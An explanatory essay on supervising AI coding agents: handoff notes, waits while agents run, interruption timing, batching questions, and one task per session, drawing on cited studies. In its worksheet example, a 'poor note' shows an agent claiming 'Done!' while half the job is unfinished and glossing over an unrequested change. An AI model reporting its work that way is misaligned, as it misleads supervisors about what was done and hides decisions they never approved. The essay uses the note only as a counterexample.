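Neither of these agent studies measured people, and two of their results are unlikely to carry over to human readers. The raw trace was the most useful record for KC and Budathoki's successor agents, which could take in all of it at once. It added about 80,000 characters to the prompt, or roughly 13,000 words, which would take a person almost an hour to read at 238 words a minute. The notes added a little under 3,000 characters, about two minutes of reading. Saving tokens is also less important when the reader is a person, because a supervisor's time usually matters more than the extra text an agent processes to write her a good note.

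The studies also can't show whether a note should repeat the request. Every successor in *Handoff Debt* was given the task description, but a supervisor's memory of what she asked for fades while she works on other things.

The lesson about checklists probably does carry over, since a person who reads only the note can't recover a missing fact from it any more than an agent can. A checklist for supervisors has to start from the questions they need to answer. The test of a correct return planned by Hapuarachchi and Edwards supplies three: the goal, the changes and the next instruction. A note that helps with all three needs six things:

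- the request
- the changes since the supervisor's last visit
- the evidence that they work, with links
- any decisions the agent made that she didn't ask for
- whatever nobody has verified
- the question she has to answer

The agent shouldn't write the whole note itself. Software can copy the request from the log, list the changed files and record the last test command with its result, as it did for part of the structured notes in *Handoff Debt*. The agent then only has to add what the log doesn't make obvious, such as its decisions and doubts.

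### Two notes about the same unfinished job

Suppose the agent working on the worksheet generator has fixed the line breaks in the preview and has not touched the PDF export. This is a poor note:

> Done! Line breaks now display correctly. I updated the rendering logic and cleaned up some related code, and all tests pass. Let me know if you'd like anything else.

This is a better one:

> This note was written at 10:10, when the agent stopped. At 10:00 you asked, "Please keep the line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF." The preview is fixed, but the PDF is not. Since your last visit, 14 lines have changed in the preview code and none in the export code (link to the changes). Screenshots show a three-line question before and after the fix (link). All 42 tests pass, but none of them exports a PDF (link to the test output). The agent also decided, without being asked, to show blank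 lines as gaps in the preview, so some saved worksheets will look longer. It has not checked worksheets with tables. The export removes line breaks when it loads a worksheet. Should the fix apply to saved worksheets as well, which may push some onto a second page, or only to new ones? The agent recommends new ones only and will leave the export unchanged until you answer.

The better note is about 150 words long and takes less than 40 seconds to read. The poor one takes about seven seconds, but a developer who relied on it would have to discover the missing PDF fix herself.

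The poor note mentions line breaks but not the two places where the developer wanted them, so she has to remember the PDF. The better note quotes her sentence, which is safer than having the agent paraphrase it, because an agent that has forgotten the PDF may leave it out.

The better note gives the preview and the PDF separate statuses, whereas "done" covers the whole job. A single status can mean little in Corvic's task table, because the software marks a delegated task as done whenever the agent working on it stops. Among 16 such tasks, it marked all three that had failed as done. An agent could still wrongly write "PDF: fixed", but the next line of the note, which software can fill in, would reveal the mistake by showing that the export code hadn't changed.

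A note that reads "Updated the rendering logic" leaves out where the developer should look and how much there is to read. If this were her third visit, a list of everything changed since the start would make her reread what she had already approved. A better note lists only the changes since her last visit and links directly to the changed lines. Hapuarachchi and Edwards give the same advice for their own tool, in which one step leads from an agent's desk to its changes.

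Both notes correctly report that all tests pass, but only the better one adds that none of the tests exports a PDF. Without that sentence, the passing tests would look to the developer like evidence that the whole job is finished. The screenshots let her judge the preview for herself.

The line "Cleaned up some related code" leaves out a decision that affects people who already use the program. The gaps in the preview may be an improvement, but the developer didn't ask for them and might not want them. Danjou and his team had no note of the assumption behind their bug.

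The poor note leaves out what the agent didn't check, so the developer can't tell whether the agent tried worksheets with tables or never thought of them. If there is nothing to report under a heading, the writer should state that, because a blank space could also mean that the writer forgot. In their hospital study, Starmer and colleagues counted a to-do list as complete only if it contained tasks or an explicit statement that there was nothing to do.

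"Let me know if you'd like anything else" leaves the developer to work out what to do next. The better note contains one question, which her request doesn't already answer. "Should I fix the PDF too?" would be a poor question because she has already asked for that. Hunt and colleagues suggest that an agent handing a task to a person should record what it has decided, what is blocking it and what answer would unblock it. The last sentence of the better note works like a contingency plan in I-PASS, so the developer knows that nothing will happen to the export while she deals with another session.

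### What even the better note can miss

An agent can list only the decisions it recognises as decisions. The agent in Danjou's example probably treated its assumption as a fact, so it might have left a heading for unrequested decisions empty. A faithful copy of the request will also lack anything the developer meant to ask for but left out.

A note that looks complete may also make its reader less careful. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat notes as history and check important claims against the files, but some still trusted the notes too much. Links help only if the supervisor opens them, and she is unlikely to open every one in every session. It seems sensible to check the evidence for the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, which in the worksheet job means exporting a PDF and looking at it.

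Repeating the main points back, as doctors do in I-PASS, could catch some misunderstandings early. The agent would start by listing the requirements it had understood, and the developer would correct the list before leaving. If the PDF were missing from the list, she would notice while she still remembered asking for it. The corrected list could then supply the note's headings, so that the agent had to account for each requirement when it stopped.

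Software could also test a note before the supervisor reads it. A second language model would receive only the note and have to state the goal, the changes and the decision still to be made. If it couldn't, the agent would have to fill the gap while it still had its conversation history. This test would have exposed the missing table count, but it can't show whether the note is accurate.

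## When should a supervisor switch between agents, and when wait?

The developer has told the worksheet agent to fix the PDF export, and it has started work. It may need one minute or ten. In the meantime she can watch it, answer the question in the server session, or work on code she is writing herself. A good handoff note would make it easier to come back to any of these, but she still loses some time whenever she switches or sits idle.

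### Waits of about a minute

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, call such intervals "agent micro-waits". They interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers who use agents daily about their two or three most recent waits.

The interviewees could rarely tell how long a wait would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent, hoping to catch mistakes early, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running commentary hard to follow, and watching often felt like wasted time. One interviewee regularly missed when an agent finished, even while watching for it.

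Eleven of the 12 people switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, and they often spent longer away than they intended. Some stayed and planned their next request, but they had nowhere to write it down without opening another tab, and a new chat had no record of the work under way.

Pu and colleagues think that waiting for an agent differs from the usual account of interruption, in which people drop one task for another and have difficulty when they return to the first. An agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, so someone who has switched to another task must also keep checking on the agent. A participant in their later experiment described the result as "your vigilance is everywhere". Someone running three agents has three things to check, even if she never opens the other windows.

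Knowing the length of the wait would help. Pu and colleagues tried having a language model predict it from the request and early progress, but they dropped the predictions because they were often too long and varied with the model and platform. The time already elapsed gives some indication. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median request took 38 seconds. A request still running at that point had a one-in-five chance of lasting at least 6.4 minutes, twice the chance it had at the start. A supervisor could wait about 40 seconds and switch only if the agent is still working. About half of her requests would finish before she left, and she would lose less than a minute on the others.

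### A side chat for the wait

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a browser extension that puts a second chat beside the agent's own. It uses the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the work so far to list choices the agent made that the user never specified, and to suggest ideas to explore next. The user can ask Sidecar questions or draft the next request in it, but it can't change the work.

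Sixteen people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web apps. Pu and colleagues encouraged them to do whatever they would normally do while waiting. The table gives the main results, with median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
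| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the agent was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |

People left much less often with Sidecar and felt less scattered. They also found the work more demanding, partly because they were thinking harder about the problem and partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One said it felt like deciding "the smaller things at the same time as the big things". Another was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new suggestions kept arriving before this person had finished following up on the last one.

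Staying in the tab is only a rough sign of attention. While waiting without Sidecar, one participant picked up a phone so that the agent would stay visible on the screen, which would appear in the logs as staying in the tab. With Sidecar, many people looked at the side chat more than at the agent's code.

It is also unclear whether people supervised the agent any better with Sidecar. Six participants said its list helped them find unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, which could prevent a long run in the wrong direction. But the small increases in understanding and in noticing choices nobody had asked for could be due to chance. Participants rated their own performance about the same with or without Sidecar, and the researchers didn't compare the quality of the finished videos and apps. Five people said they used the tool more because it was new.

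Each participant also supervised only one agent. The experiment therefore supports staying with an agent when no other session needs attention, but it can't show whether a supervisor should stay while a second agent waits for an answer. Part of the benefit of staying may not require special software. Six participants used the side chat to store ideas and draft requests that they couldn't yet send, which they could have done in a plain text file. While the worksheet agent works on the export, for example, the developer could note that she also wants to test an unusually long worksheet.

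### Which switches cost most

In *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects*, Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues (2018) studied task switching by developers who had no agents. They began with 44,515 tasks that 23 developers at the software company SET recorded between 2013 and 2017. The developers switched away from 59% of these tasks and never resumed 29% of those they left.

That count was only the motivation for the study. The main analysis covers 4,910 tasks by 17 developers at another company, Arcurve, with 100 interruptions from each person. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues judged how disruptive an interruption was by how long the task stayed suspended and how many more interruptions occurred in the meantime. They didn't measure resumption lag, so a "disruptive" switch kept people away for longer, but they may have resumed quickly once they came back.

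By these measures, switches that developers chose themselves were more disruptive than those caused by outside events. This held for all five kinds of work studied (architecture, programming, testing, interface design and deployment). Yet 81% of the 132 developers who answered a separate survey believed that outside interruptions were worse, mostly because they couldn't control the timing.

The survey suggests another explanation for the result. The most common reason people gave for an unplanned switch was being blocked, for example by a technical problem. A blocked task may stay suspended for a long time no matter who decides to leave it, so the logs don't prove that choosing to switch caused the harm. However, Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues cite experiments by Katidioti and colleagues in which self-chosen interruptions were also the more disruptive kind.

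A developer who leaves a working agent is much like one who leaves a blocked task. She chooses to leave, she can't continue until something else happens, and she probably thinks the switch is harmless because it was her own idea. A reminder, or an alert from the agent when it stops, would at least make her more likely to return.

Which session the supervisor switches to also matters. Architecture, programming and deployment tasks stayed suspended longer when developers switched to a different project. One survey respondent explained that "there's more context you have to bring back up". This is a reason to spend a short wait on another session in the same project. But the theory of memory for goals implies that sessions with similar requests are easier to confuse. A session in the same project with a clearly different request may be a good compromise, but nobody seems to have tested this.

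Small, self-contained jobs are another option. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, only two participants reported continuing their task in another tab. They asked a second agent for restaurant names or a logo, which needed very little background from the main job.

### Leaving at the end of a step

How much a switch disrupts work also depends on when the supervisor leaves a task. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) describes an experiment in which 50 people did tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a short passage. Occasionally, a window covered their work and asked them to choose a headline for a news story or decide what to do with some shares. Half of the participants got these requests halfway through a task, and the other half got the same ones between tasks.

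People interrupted by the window halfway through tasks took 3 to 27% longer on them than on tasks they did without a break, not counting the time spent on the window itself. The slowdown was largest for counting and adding and smallest for filling in a form. People interrupted between tasks didn't slow down. They also made half as many errors as those interrupted halfway and found the interruptions less annoying.

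Oddly, the extra errors weren't concentrated in the tasks where the window appeared. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption reserve some attention for it, and so do slightly worse throughout. If they are right, an agent that might interrupt a developer at any moment could make her own code worse even during an hour when it doesn't interrupt her.

Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, compared interruptions at different moments within a task. They had earlier tracked people's pupil size, which changes with mental effort, to find the easiest and hardest points to break off. When filing e-mails, for example, the easiest point comes just after dropping a message into its folder, and the hardest comes between selecting a message and dragging it. Twelve people then did three kinds of computer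 task while an experimenter interrupted them at chosen moments. They took 2.06 seconds to resume after an interruption at the easiest point, 6.69 seconds after one at the hardest, and 5.66 seconds after one at a random moment. These times ran until the first action that advanced the task, rather than the first click of any kind.

The good and bad moments were only seconds apart, so a very short delay was enough to get the benefit, which was itself only about four seconds. Iqbal and Bailey think that such savings add up over months, but these experiments don't show whether waiting for a good moment would save minutes for a supervisor who loses minutes at each return.

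*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes three sizes of break in a programmer's work. A small one comes when the programmer stops editing and runs the code, a medium one when they move from one source file to another, and a large one when they turn from programming to something unrelated. In earlier experiments, interruptions at larger breaks had disrupted people less. The Oasis software holds a notification until the programmer reaches a break of a chosen size. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) found that software could detect breaks reasonably well but had trouble telling their sizes apart. Delivering notifications at breaks still reduced people's frustration.

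Sending an instruction is a natural break for a supervisor, because her part of the job is then done until the agent reports back. If the server agent asks a question while the developer is halfway through checking the worksheet files, she should usually finish checking and send the PDF instruction before she answers. Waiting also gives her time to prepare for returning to the worksheets, for instance by noting what she will check next.

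She could also turn alerts off and look at her agents only when it suits her. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) describe the argument that people left to themselves will pick better moments to switch. But according to *Oasis*, their study found that people would rather put up with notifications than keep checking for new information. In Pu and colleagues' experiment with agents, repeated checking scattered people's attention. An alert that waits for the end of a step avoids both badly timed interruptions and repeated checking, as long as the question can wait.

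### Letting questions wait

In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents doing side jobs should need only occasional attention. The job should continue while its owner does something else, and when she returns, she should see its state and the available actions without rereading the conversation. Questions that can wait should stay quietly available until she returns, but urgent ones should get a stronger signal.

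This is a position paper with no user study. Its prototype, Orvlet, shows each job as a small label at the edge of the screen that fades after three seconds without activity. The examples are playing music, counting down to a break and comparing share prices, all of which a person can check at a glance. The worksheet changes wouldn't fit on such a label. Jin and colleagues also leave open how an agent should decide which questions are urgent. They note that grouping questions reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent decision.

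Suppose a developer is writing her own code while her agents send her six requests an hour, and she needs three minutes to get back into her code after each interruption. She loses 18 minutes an hour if she answers each request as it arrives, but only 6 if she answers them in batches every half hour. With batches, though, requests that arrive at random times wait 15 minutes on average, so the agents wait a total of 90 minutes for every hour she works.

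| When she answers | Her time lost getting back into her code | Average wait per request | Total waiting by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As requests arrive | 18 minutes | None | None |
| Three times an hour | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 agent-minutes |
| Twice an hour | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 90 agent-minutes |
| Once an hour | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 180 agent-minutes |

The table leaves out the time she spends reading and answering the requests, which is assumed to be the same in every row.

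As the supervisor leaves longer gaps between sittings, each minute she saves makes the agents wait longer. Answering three times an hour saves her nine minutes and adds 60 agent-minutes of waiting, or just under seven for each minute saved. Cutting back from three sittings to two saves three more minutes and adds ten agent-minutes of waiting for each. Going from two to one saves another three, but adds 30 for each.

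Batching therefore makes sense when her own work is hard to get back into and nobody needs the agents' results soon. Answering at once is better when the server bug is affecting customers, when one agent's question is holding up several others, or when she can resume her own work within seconds. If resuming took her the 6.69 seconds that Iqbal and Bailey measured at the worst moments, answering in two sittings an hour would save her less than half a minute and still leave the agents waiting a combined 90 minutes.

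The effect of waiting depends largely on how many agents the questions come from. If six agents each ask one question an hour, the 90 minutes they spend waiting are a quarter of their combined time. If a single agent asks a question after every ten minutes of work, it can't ask the next one until it has an answer. With two sittings an hour, it would work for ten minutes, wait for twenty, and get a third as much done. The supervisor would also find only one question at each sitting, so each answer would still take her three minutes.

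Batching also saves nothing in some other cases. If only two requests arrive in an hour, one in each half, answering them in two sittings takes her the same six minutes as answering each at once, and the agents wait an extra half-hour in total. Batching also saves nothing if she has no work of her own to return to, because she has to recover the context of each session whatever order she takes them in. Fan-out assumes this kind of supervisor, who only moves from one agent to the next.

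Osmani recommends batching reviews, based on his own experience. He thinks reviewing four agents in one sitting takes much less effort than checking one, doing something else, and coming back after losing the context. Batching plausibly reduces interruptions to his other work, but each of the four reviews still needs its own context, and he describes running five agents as reloading context from scratch five times. Reviews of related sessions might share some context, which would reduce the effort.

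The saving also depends on delay not making the requests harder to answer. If the developer forgot enough in the meantime to need two more minutes per request, the extra 12 minutes would cancel the whole saving from answering twice an hour.

Osmani also hands isolated jobs to background agents, which often need him only at the end. He doesn't run several jobs at once when the work is mostly judgement, such as tracking down a strange bug, and sometimes he closes all his agents to think about one problem. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the arithmetic, because jobs that need him only at the end produce few requests and can wait until his next sitting.

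### One task per session

When the worksheet agent finishes, the developer could avoid a switch by typing the server bug into the same conversation. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how mixing tasks in one conversation affects the agent, but not how it affects the person supervising it.

Researchers prepared 200 programming tasks from 19 Python projects, each as a series of requests like those a developer might send over several visits. In one version, the agent received only the requests for that task. In the other, requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same project were mixed into the same conversation. Each task had its own copy of the files, so the agent's changes for one task couldn't overwrite those for another. Hidden tests checked only the main task.

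All seven combinations of model and coding tool solved fewer tasks when several were mixed in one conversation. The drop ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points and averaged 11.5. For example, Claude Opus 5 at a medium reasoning setting solved 53.5% of the tasks when they were given separately and 41.5% in mixed sessions. The agents confused the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they had already done. One agent planned to collect the changes from several tasks when submitting its work on a single task.

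The drop was 14.9 points when the other tasks concerned a different part of the code, compared with 8.1 points otherwise. The two groups contained different tasks, so location may not be the cause, but the pattern resembles the one at Arcurve, where developers left tasks suspended for longer after switching projects.

Some of the drop might have come from running out of time, because an agent could continue after a timeout at most three times per session, however many tasks the session contained. But a further test suggests that most of the drop came from mixing tasks in one conversation. Chang and colleagues added software that showed the model mainly the current task's history and kept a short record of each task's progress. With this software, two models that had solved 31.5% and 43% of the tasks in mixed sessions solved 47% and 48.5%, within one percentage point of their results without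 mixing.

Mixing tasks also increased token use. The work agents did after returning to the main task alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as an entire session devoted to that task, probably because the model repeatedly processed the history of the other tasks.

Starting a new session for each task avoids these losses, since agents did best with one task per conversation. The supervisor has another window to keep track of, but also a cleaner record to return to. If the developer had put the server bug into the worksheet session, her request about the PDF would now be above an hour of server logs, and she would have to find it before checking whether the agent had done what she asked.
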